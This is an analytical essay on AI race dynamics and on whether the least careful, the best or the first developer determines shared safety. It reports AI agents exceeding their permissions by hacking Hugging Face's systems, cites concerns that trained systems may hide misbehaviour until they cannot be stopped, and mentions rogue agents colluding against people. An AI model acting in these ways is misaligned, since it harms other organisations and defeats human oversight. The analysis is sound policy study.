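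Kraus doubts the book's premises. Engineers can pause AI training, run tests and make changes, which nobody could do with natural selection. AI systems might also help researchers learn to align their successors (give them the goals their developers intend), and others could watch for signs of trouble. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on systems too weak to kill everyone reveal little about systems that could. Kraus answers that this assumes a sharp break between the two kinds of system, which is far from certain.

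If Kraus is right that a careful developer might succeed, the quality of each developer's precautions matters again. The case for restraint still wouldn't require certain extinction, since Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance would justify a halt. But a lower probability changes how the developers' risks combine. If each superintelligence had an independent 10 percent chance of causing extinction, the total risk would depend on the number of builders as well as the carelessness of the worst one.

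### How a race lowers the minimum

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a more moderate case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an international relations paper from October 2026. They are unsure whether a superintelligence would have harmful goals, but think the possibility is serious enough to act on. They argue that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, which may result in "the least cautious actor determining the outcome". That actor could intend harm or simply fail to align its system. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) in 37 countries. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them.

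Their main addition is that a race can lower the minimum, much as the prize did in the weakest-link game. A government that fears its rival will gain a decisive advantage may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control over AI if the alternative were falling behind.

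The same paper describes how one actor's effort could help everyone. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a state that learned how to align one would have a reason to share the method, and others would probably adopt it. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But these devices barely reduce a country's military strength. A rival would be less eager to adopt an alignment method that added months to the development of each system.

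### The unilateralist's curse

The weakest-link argument holds even if no developer is malicious or racing the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that a group can take a harmful step too often even if all its members want what is best for everyone. One of its examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, decided that a dozen or two would do little harm and imported them for hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

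In their model, each of several actors can take some step alone, such as releasing a new AI system. Nobody knows the step's true value to the world, which in this case is negative. Each actor estimates the value with some error, as likely to be too high as too low, and goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. The group holds back only if every estimate is negative, so the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. The average of the estimates may be quite accurate, but the highest tends to be too high, and more so in a larger group. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. As Armstrong (2016) explains in a *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the winner may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

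If each of N actors has an independent probability p of wrongly judging the step to be good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose ten developers can each release the same unsafe system, and each has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, which leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one releases it. With two developers, the chance of a release would be about 10 percent. If the ten developers faced five such decisions in a row, each about a different unsafe system, the chance of at least one release would be about 92 percent.

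All the developers in this example are equally careful. The weakest link is whichever one happens to make the worst mistake, and nobody knows which one it will be. Another developer therefore increases the risk even if it is no more careless than the rest, as it would under a shared hazard.

#### Shared mistakes and shared evidence

The 40 percent figure assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. In the notes to an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge that real actors are likely to have overlapping information. Ten developers that rely on the same flawed test may all be right or all wrong together, and the risk is then closer to that of a single developer.

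The table shows how much this matters when each developer's chance of error stays at 5 percent, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means they are identical. In the last column, the developers average their estimates and all act on the result.

| Correlation between errors | Chance of release if each decides alone | Chance of release if all act on the average |
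|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Pooling evidence helps most when developers have run different tests and made different mistakes. If they all share a blind spot, pooling evidence won't reveal it. Developers would therefore do much better to use varied tests and routinely share the results than to all use the same test, even though using the same test lowers the risk when each decides alone.

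Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing data and reasoning as a first defence, but they expect it to fail in some cases. Actors may not know who the others are, the information may be dangerous to spread, and people often still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Competition makes sharing harder, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to encourage secrecy.

An actor can also correct for the curse on its own by asking what it would believe if it were the only one in favour, and demanding a larger margin of safety. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, when true values and errors are equally variable, two actors do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate of the value is above 0.54 standard deviations. For four actors, the threshold is 1 standard deviation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse does not affect every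 group of independent actors, because those who allow for their own fallibility act more cautiously.

In the example with ten developers and independent errors, the chance of a release would fall from 40 percent to 4 percent if all ten adopted a margin of one standard deviation. If only nine did, it would fall to about 8 percent. The tenth developer would account for more than half of the remaining risk, but the restraint of the other nine would still have removed most of the original risk. The curse is therefore a milder problem than the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument, in which one determined builder undoes everybody else's restraint.

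There is less reason to expect this correction from companies in a race. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, but a developer that stands to gain from a release has a motive to proceed even when it suspects that others are right to hold back.

#### Leaving the decision to the group

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that actors defer to the group, for example by holding a majority vote or following existing law. Their example of success is a moratorium on experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) that American microbiologists agreed to in 1974. It held until a conference at Asilomar produced safety guidelines in February 1975. National law is a weaker remedy for dangers that cross borders, because the country most optimistic about a step is the most likely to permit it. The opposite problem arises when every country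 must ratify a treaty before it takes effect, because the country that thinks worst of it can block it for all.

Deferring to the majority can prevent valuable changes, many of which began with people who ignored it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the paper, argues that unilateral action has generally been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have improved history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, presumably against the wishes of most colleagues with access. They suggest that successful acts of defiance may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons.

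For AI, the choice between these positions depends mainly on whether a mistake can be undone. A society can accept many failed experiments in exchange for a few great successes if it survives the failures. Bostrom and colleagues find that the unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible actions, though undoing them still takes resources and people may notice the harm too late.

### Only capable actors count

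Most of the world's careless AI developers probably can't build a system capable of global disaster, so the weakest link is the least careful developer among those who can. Suppose a fourth developer joins the three with disaster risks of 1, 5 and 30 percent, and it would have a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster if it could build the same kind of system. Under the weakest-link rule, the shared risk stays at 30 percent while the newcomer lacks the money and chips, and rises to 90 percent once it has them.

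For now the group is small. Blomquist and colleagues observe that a few leading developers and states have disproportionate power over AI safety, which should make agreement easier than it would be among 37 countries. But the group tends to grow as AI becomes cheaper to build. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a system of a given ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 15 of the same chips in eight years. They put the cost of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. The decline could also be abrupt, since the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold on its own.

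Nobody can be sure that the trend will last, or that such a small cluster would ever be enough for a superintelligence. If the trend does last, an agreement among a handful of companies could work for some years and then fail because of someone who never joined it. Careful developers would have contributed to that failure if their research made powerful systems cheaper to build. This is partly why Scher and colleagues want to restrict some AI research as well as the largest training runs.

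### When others can contain the damage

The weakest-link rule also fails to the extent that other people can contain or repair the harm, as with Brooks's nervous landowner. If defenders could stop nine out of ten failures by the developer with a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, the risk from that developer would fall to 3 percent. That risk would depend on both the developer's carelessness and the defenders' skill.

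Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be good enough. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defence can eventually win, as it might in computer security, AI systems may be able to attack before anyone has strengthened all the important targets. Kraus is more hopeful, pointing out that laboratories and AI companies could tighten their security and that a rogue system might face billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that those agents would side with one another instead of with people.

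In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (*Washington Examiner*, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part over six days. The incident is some evidence for this case because one company's failure to control its AI directly harmed another company. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a decision not to release it would not have prevented the harm.

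But the damage depended on the victim's precautions as well as the attacker's. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, and that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face detected the attack largely with its own AI, and OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its systems.

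The incident doesn't show that OpenAI was the least careful developer, since other companies may have had similar failures without disclosing them. It also isn't strong evidence that defenders could contain a superintelligence. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. A more capable system might conceal its activity from the defenders' AI, or do irreversible harm before anyone could respond.

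## The case that one careful leader can protect everyone

A careless developer determines everyone's safety only if nobody can correct or contain its mistakes. Some people think a careful developer could do one or the other, in which case the best-shot rule applies. They point to three mechanisms. One group may solve a safety problem and let everyone else copy the solution. Safe and capable AI may find and block the harm that unsafe AI would do. Or a careful developer may be so far ahead that it can slow down without being overtaken, or so powerful that the careless projects behind it no longer matter.

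### A method that everyone can copy

Finding a way to control an advanced AI system may take a great deal of work, but somebody only has to do it once. Copying the answer takes much less, and developers have a selfish reason to copy it, since they don't want AI that disobeys them. A small research group could therefore protect the world without having power over anybody.

A published method only helps with the developers that use it, however. The 30 percent developer in the earlier example could read everything the safest one published and remain just as dangerous. As a rough formula, if nobody can contain the damage:

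shared safety = quality of the best method × lowest share of it that any developer applies

The quality of the method follows the best-shot rule, but its use follows the weakest-link rule.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained in 2022 why developers might decline to do the extra work that real safety requires. Making a system safe enough to sell may take much less work than making it safe enough to trust with great power. If a system misbehaves in tests, its developer can train the behaviour away, but the training may only teach the system to hide it until nobody can stop the system. A developer that wants obedient AI might settle for the kind of safety that takes less work. Karnofsky thought the situation would be nerve-wracking even if real safety took only about 10 percent more effort, because so many developers could choose to skip it.

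Researchers can respond by making precautions less burdensome as well as more effective. In the weakest-link game with a lead worth 2, taking the precaution reduced a developer's payoff by 3, so a developer that expected its rival to be careful did better by skipping it. If research cut that reduction to 1, the same developer would get 3 by being careful and 2 by skipping. This would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game, even if the precaution became no more effective.

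Safety research can also make AI more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues warned. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) mention an OpenAI plan, possibly now obsolete, to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one and have it work on alignment. Such a system could presumably work on capabilities too. They also describe a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that compares the most capable AI a developer could handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. By that measure, a discovery that makes AI slightly more capable is still worth publishing if it makes AI much easier to control. Karnofsky advised sharing safety methods widely, sharing demonstrations of dangerous abilities selectively, and never sharing anything that would let someone copy a dangerous system. He admitted that some results would fit more than one category.

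Even if everyone adopted a perfect method of alignment, other dangers would remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of AI catastrophe, and alignment removes only one, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. A malicious owner could still misuse an AI system that obeys its owner. Countries might go to war to stop each other from building powerful AI. Rapid change could wear down institutions until they collapsed, or competition could lead people to hand over more and more decisions to machines. These are largely political problems, and a technical discovery by one group can't solve them for everyone.

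### Defence by safe AI

Karnofsky compared the development of AI to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the runners. A careful developer that runs too fast may set off a mine itself, but if it stops, less careful people will take the lead. He hoped that careful actors would together have enough power at every stage to contain the careless ones, either by preventing the release of dangerous systems or by preventing those systems from causing a catastrophe. They would probably need powerful AI of their own, so he wanted them to hold systems back while safety was in doubt and release them urgently once it wasn't.

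Safe AI in wide use could protect people by finding and repairing security holes before a hostile system exploited them. An escaped system seeking money or human allies would have to compete with other AI of similar ability. Governments could also use AI to look for dangerous projects. These protections have a great advantage over a published safety method because they don't require the careless developer's agreement.

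Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for speeding up technologies that favour defenders, such as secure software and protection against epidemics. He calls this "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin wants many people to build and control these defences, so his proposal relies less on one leader than Karnofsky's does. One good vaccine design can still serve everybody, but a city's protection from disease also depends on how many buildings have clean air. Rendall and colleagues note that several other writers want AI that favours defenders, though they think more research is needed to learn whether developers can make superintelligence do so.

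For defence to work, the defenders must be able to trust their AI, which means that somebody must already have solved much of the alignment problem. They also have to succeed nearly every time. Suppose ten dangerous systems escape over several years, and defenders have an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 65 percent. If defenders have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, that risk falls to about 10 percent.

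The protection also has to reach the people who need it. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *AI #197* in December that the US government and eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The appeal followed recent advances in breaking codes and computer security. Mowshowitz added that some of AI's new abilities could be terrifying if American companies' closed models didn't have a large lead. Such a lead gives everyone time to replace weak encryption before a hostile actor can break it. But every bank and hospital has to make the change for itself, and the slowest will remain exposed.

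### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for the United States keeping its lead in the essay *Situational Awareness*. As Rendall and colleagues recount it, the country should compete fiercely to stay ahead, partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead by putting extra work into alignment when AI began to improve itself rapidly, without falling behind. The American government could also negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

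Researchers may need the most capable AI systems to do the most useful safety work, because findings about weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones and because capable AI can do some of the research itself. A careful developer that stayed well behind might therefore learn the wrong lessons. Safety tests are also of little use to a developer that would fall too far behind if it stopped after bad results, and a lead gives a developer time to stop.

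But a leader's lead shrinks when it slows down to work on safety. Suppose it is 12 months ahead. If it stops for five months while the follower carries on, its lead falls to seven months. If it slows to half speed instead, the follower catches up after 24 months, when the leader has reached a point it could have reached 12 months earlier. Either way, a leader that doesn't want to fall behind can delay its progress by no more than its original lead.

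In practice it may have less time than that. If imitation lets the follower advance 25 percent faster than the leader's usual speed, a leader that stops completely loses its 12-month lead in under ten months. If the follower steals the leader's model, the lead could vanish almost at once. The leader may also need time to set up defences before the follower builds something equally dangerous. If making a new system safe takes five months and setting up defences takes four more, a 12-month lead would be enough. But Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company might need six months to catch up, which would leave the leader three months short.

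The leader is much better off if the follower slows down too. If both developers move at half speed, the leader gets twice as long to work on each generation of AI, and its advantage in capability doesn't shrink. A careful leader therefore has more to gain from an agreement to slow down than from a slightly longer lead, provided it can check whether the follower is complying.

Aschenbrenner now expects events to move faster. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, he predicted in a November 24 letter to investors that 2027 alone would bring about three years of AI progress, because AI has begun to speed up its own development. He runs a hedge fund, so he isn't a neutral observer. If he is right, a six-month lead will soon amount to as much capability as an 18-month lead did before. It would give the leader more power, but still only six months to negotiate a treaty or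 pass a law. Safety research might speed up too if AI does most of it. Even so, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work before a more capable one replaces it.

#### Whether the leader would slow down

A lead protects other people only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. The leader may be unwilling, as in the earlier best-shot game with a prize, because it can value keeping its lead more than the safety that giving some up would provide.

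Company and government leaders often argue that democracies must stay ahead. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win the race. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing the country's rivals.

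Most of this concerns who should be ahead, which bears on safety only if the winner then takes more care. Amodei has said that developers should take more care, and in September 2026 he proposed pacing development across the whole frontier, as Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes. President Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' pleas for regulation a Trojan horse, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece critical of both men. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, although Aschenbrenner's plan relies on a government that would prioritize alignment.

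Political events have differed from Aschenbrenner's expectations in other ways too. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his dated forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. He expected governments to tighten security around AI, but the United States loosened its export controls and companies made commercial deals.

There is also some doubt about the motives behind the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used fear of China to argue for lighter regulation and more military contracts. It acknowledges that some proponents sincerely believe the argument, but suggests that they may have misread China's aims.

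### A decisive strategic advantage

A leader with enough power wouldn't have to worry about the follower catching up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination" (quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). In the usual account of how AI could provide this, large numbers of systems that can do most human work, including research, would speed up science and the economy. The country that controlled them could turn its wealth and inventions into overwhelming military strength.

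If a careful actor gained such an advantage, it could stop every dangerous project, including those whose owners had refused its safety methods or got around its defences. Everyone's safety would then depend only on how careful that actor was. This is the purest form of the best-shot view because it needs no cooperation from anyone else.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough. If AI capability were measured in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. The leading country's AI might design better weapons, but the country would still have to build them in large numbers, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. A rival that fell behind could also steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and only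 the top level would reliably keep out a determined and well-funded state.

The usual reply is that self-improving AI could turn a small lead into an enormous one before anyone could copy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that people would also be more likely to lose control of AI that improved so fast. A country that can't control its own AI has no decisive advantage, however powerful the AI is.

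A leader also can't easily keep a decisive advantage while taking time to make its AI safe. If it is 12 months ahead and needs to be nine months ahead to dominate its rival, it can spend only three months on safety. If it takes longer, it has time to solve the alignment problem but no longer has the power to stop others. If it keeps its full lead, it may dominate the world with AI it hasn't made safe.

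### How rivals respond

Trying to take the lead can also change what everyone else does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with how the racers see the contest, then adjust that view in two steps. The table shows one country's payoffs. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
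| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the full dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Also doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas, so both countries race. In the last row, a country that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing, but one that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore not the worse choice in any row, as long as the rival's decision is fixed.

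The case against racing depends on the rival's decision not being fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that the numbers are literal and that the rival will certainly race if this country does. Racing then yields 2 on the racers' own view, so holding back is better if the chance that the rival races anyway is below one third. In the two lower rows, racing yields only 1, so holding back is better if that chance is below two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race either way. They also expect cooperation to bring further benefits, such as joint safety research. In the last row, any such benefit would make mutual restraint better than racing alone, and the contest would become an assurance game.

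They argued in July 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between countries. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still saw no clear sign that China was racing to superintelligence, but warned that it might feel forced to if Americans kept insisting on a race. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he strongly rejected the idea of a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone wishes to slow down but feels forced to race. If some developers simply want to go fast, a careful one won't change their minds by holding back, and it may do more good by staying near the front.

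#### The temptation to strike first

A rival that can't keep up might also try to stop the leader by force, for example by sabotaging a data centre or firing missiles at one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such attacks are especially plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. Advanced AI might also find a country's nuclear submarines and missile launchers, which would threaten its ability to retaliate. A government that feared this might act early in a crisis, even if the fear were mistaken.

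Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. Many policymakers may also regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the danger would grow if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, which is also when Aschenbrenner's leader would want to slow down and do extra safety work. Katzke and Futerman also consider a race to superintelligence self-defeating.

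### The danger of a protector

A country that could stop every careless AI project could also stop political opposition. AI Impacts described how leaders might keep the benefits of superintelligence for themselves, either by building in values that favoured their own country or allies or by controlling the system directly. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a foreign dictatorship permanent. Rendall and colleagues replied that an American monopoly could also help a dictator take power at home.

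Supporters of a democratic lead answer that someone may win the AI race even if democracies don't compete, and that a democracy is less likely to abuse its victory. That is a reasonable view of democracies today. But courts and elections restrain leaders partly because officials and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, and a government that used AI to do their work would need fewer people to obey it.

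The mechanisms give the leader very different amounts of power. A research group that publishes a safety method has no power over anyone and can only hope that others will use it. Defences such as secure software give their maker little control over other people, and even a rival can benefit from them. A leader with a decisive advantage does not need anyone else's consent, so every other country has a reason to prevent it from gaining one. A careful leader could promise in advance to use such power only for protection, but nobody could hold it to the promise once it had the power.

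## The case that the first to finish decides

A careless developer could also gain a decisive advantage, or cause a disaster that leaves no rivals. If the first to finish does either, the first-finisher rule applies, and how careful the later developers are makes no difference, even if one of them is the most or least careful in the race.

Precautions take time, so careless developers have a better chance of winning, and every developer has a reason to become more careless. Formal models of AI races mostly examine the second effect.

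### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model on which most later work builds. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so more safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

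A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") measures how much the team dislikes a rival's victory. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s minus the lead, so winning is worth at most about s − lead to the follower. Staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore stays behind only if

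(1 − e) × s ≥ s − lead, which simplifies to s ≤ lead / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of lead / e, or full safety if the lead is at least e. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Follower's payoff | Follower's payoff if both were fully safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
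| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For example, if enmity is 0.5 and both teams start fully safe, the follower can win by cutting its safety to 0.79, which raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.79. The leader goes back in front by cutting its own safety to 0.98, the follower cuts to 0.77, and so on until the leader is at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2. The follower then stops, because it would get 0.2 whether or not it overtook the leader.

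The leader wins whether or not the teams race to cut corners, so the race only adds a 60 percent chance of disaster. If both teams stayed fully safe, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. Only the follower would be tempted to break an agreement to stay safe, because the leader would win anyway. The leader therefore needs a way to check on the follower or to make second place more attractive. At an enmity of 1, the follower has nothing to gain from an agreement.

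### More teams and more information

The number of teams matters mainly because it affects the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum is 1, the most capable team leads the next by 0.33 on average with two teams and by 0.17 with five. A higher maximum makes capability more important relative to cutting corners.

They also vary what the teams know. Each team may know every team's capability, only its own, or none at all. In 2013 they thought the last case was close to the truth, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI. Published test scores now give developers at least a rough idea of where they stand. The table gives the average risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas at an enmity of 0.5.

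| Maximum capability | Teams | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The paper's results only partly support its abstract, which states that the danger increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Teams are safest when they know neither, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change anything. But two teams that know everyone's capability run less risk than two that know only their own when the maximum capability is 1, and more risk when it is 5.

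The difference comes from who takes the risks. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, so the danger is that a weak team wins. When they know every team's capability, the leader cuts corners if another team is close behind. If capabilities vary widely, the teams are very unlikely to all be weak, but two of them are fairly likely to be close together.

For the same reason, extra teams don't always make a race more dangerous. They do if the teams know everyone's capability. But if each team knows only its own and skill matters a great deal, a larger field makes the winner more likely to be a highly capable team, which can be careful and still win. In that case, the table shows the risk falling from 3 percent with two teams to 1 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, since splitting them up would help only in unusual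 circumstances.

### When luck helps decide the winner

In this model the slightest advantage guarantees victory, which seldom happens in real research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A setting called decisiveness determines how much a higher score improves the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 99 percent if it is 50. When decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety is again its lead divided by enmity.

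Races are generally safer when luck matters more, because cutting corners improves the chance of winning by less. Luck also changes how information affects safety. In one simulation with high enmity, knowing both sides' capabilities, rather than only one's own, made the race safer when decisiveness was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a side with a score advantage of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, so knowing both sides' capabilities can make a race more dangerous even when luck still matters a good deal.

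Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. They spent heavily on building one and then tested it, although some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

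Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of the harm secrecy can do. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proving that they had many, and the US Air Force privately believed it was far behind. When the Americans discovered the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, and a large stock of missiles is not quite the same as a neglected safety test.

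For AI, the theory implies that a race becomes more dangerous as the route to the goal becomes clearer. Skipping a few months of testing may gain a developer little while nobody knows which methods will work, but once everyone knows what to build, it may decide who builds it first.

### When the loser's care counts too

The most important finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues for the choice between composition rules comes from relaxing another assumption. Both sides in a technology race may run dangerous tests before either wins, so the loser's precautions can matter too. They therefore write shared safety as a weighted average:

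shared safety = w × winner's safety + (1 − w) × loser's safety

When w = 1, only the winner's safety counts, which is the first-finisher rule, and when w = 0.5, both sides' safety counts equally. In this model, the more the loser's safety counts, the more dangerous the race becomes, whatever the two sides know about each other.

This happens because each developer chooses its precautions for its own benefit. Suppose a developer can make its own system 10 percentage points safer by giving up some speed. It gets all 10 points when it wins if only the winner's care counts, but only 5 if both sides' care counts equally, and the lost speed hurts its chance of winning just as much either way. When both count, it also gets half of its protection from its rival's care, however careless it is itself. So it takes fewer precautions, and its rival does the same. Economists call this kind of problem moral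 hazard, in which people take less care because somebody else bears part of the consequences.

Giving the loser some weight can raise the risk considerably. One example is a race between two developers that know neither their own capability nor each other's, with a maximum capability of 1, an enmity of 1 and no luck. If only the winner counts, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50 percent. The risk rises to 62.5 percent if the loser has a quarter of the weight, and to 75 percent if it has half. Lower enmity weakens this effect, because a developer that wouldn't mind losing still cares whether its own carelessness spoils the rival's success.

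A second reason for the extra danger is that when both sides know each other's capability, the loser is usually the weaker one, and it has probably cut more corners trying to catch up. Giving its precautions more weight brings that carelessness into the total.

This moves the first-finisher rule only part of the way towards the weakest-link rule. The loser's weight never exceeds one half, so shared safety is at worst an average of the two developers' levels, as under the sum rule, and not the lower of the two. The moral hazard depends on that averaging, because under a true weakest-link rule a developer that takes less care than its rival lowers everyone's safety by the full amount and gets no protection from the rival's care.

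A race still does harm under the weakest-link rule. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose shared safety equals the lower of the two developers' levels. Any common level up to 0.4 is then stable, but above 0.4 the follower does better by undercutting the leader. Without an agreement, the two can therefore do no better than 0.4, the result under the first-finisher rule, and they may settle on something worse.

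### The desperate follower

In the models so far, a larger lead makes the leader safer when everyone knows who is ahead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a larger lead can also make the follower more dangerous. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Even a state that is behind has some chance of winning with its current technology.

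A simplified version of the follower's choice shows why it might gamble. Suppose the follower expects the leader to win if the follower waits. The follower loses e if the leader wins, and both sides lose 1 if there is a disaster. If the follower deploys now, it has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, a 19 percent chance of winning and a 70 percent chance of achieving nothing, after which the leader wins.

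- At an enmity of 0.6, deploying costs it 0.11 + 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.53 on average, which is less than the 0.6 it loses by waiting.
- At an enmity of 0.3, deploying costs it 0.32 and waiting only 0.3, so it waits.

If its chance of winning were only 5 percent, the follower would wait even at an enmity of 0.6. A follower is therefore dangerous when it hates to lose and is close enough to have a chance of winning. A tie can be safer than a gap, because a follower that caught up could deploy an equally powerful system that it understood better. A frightened leader may also deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

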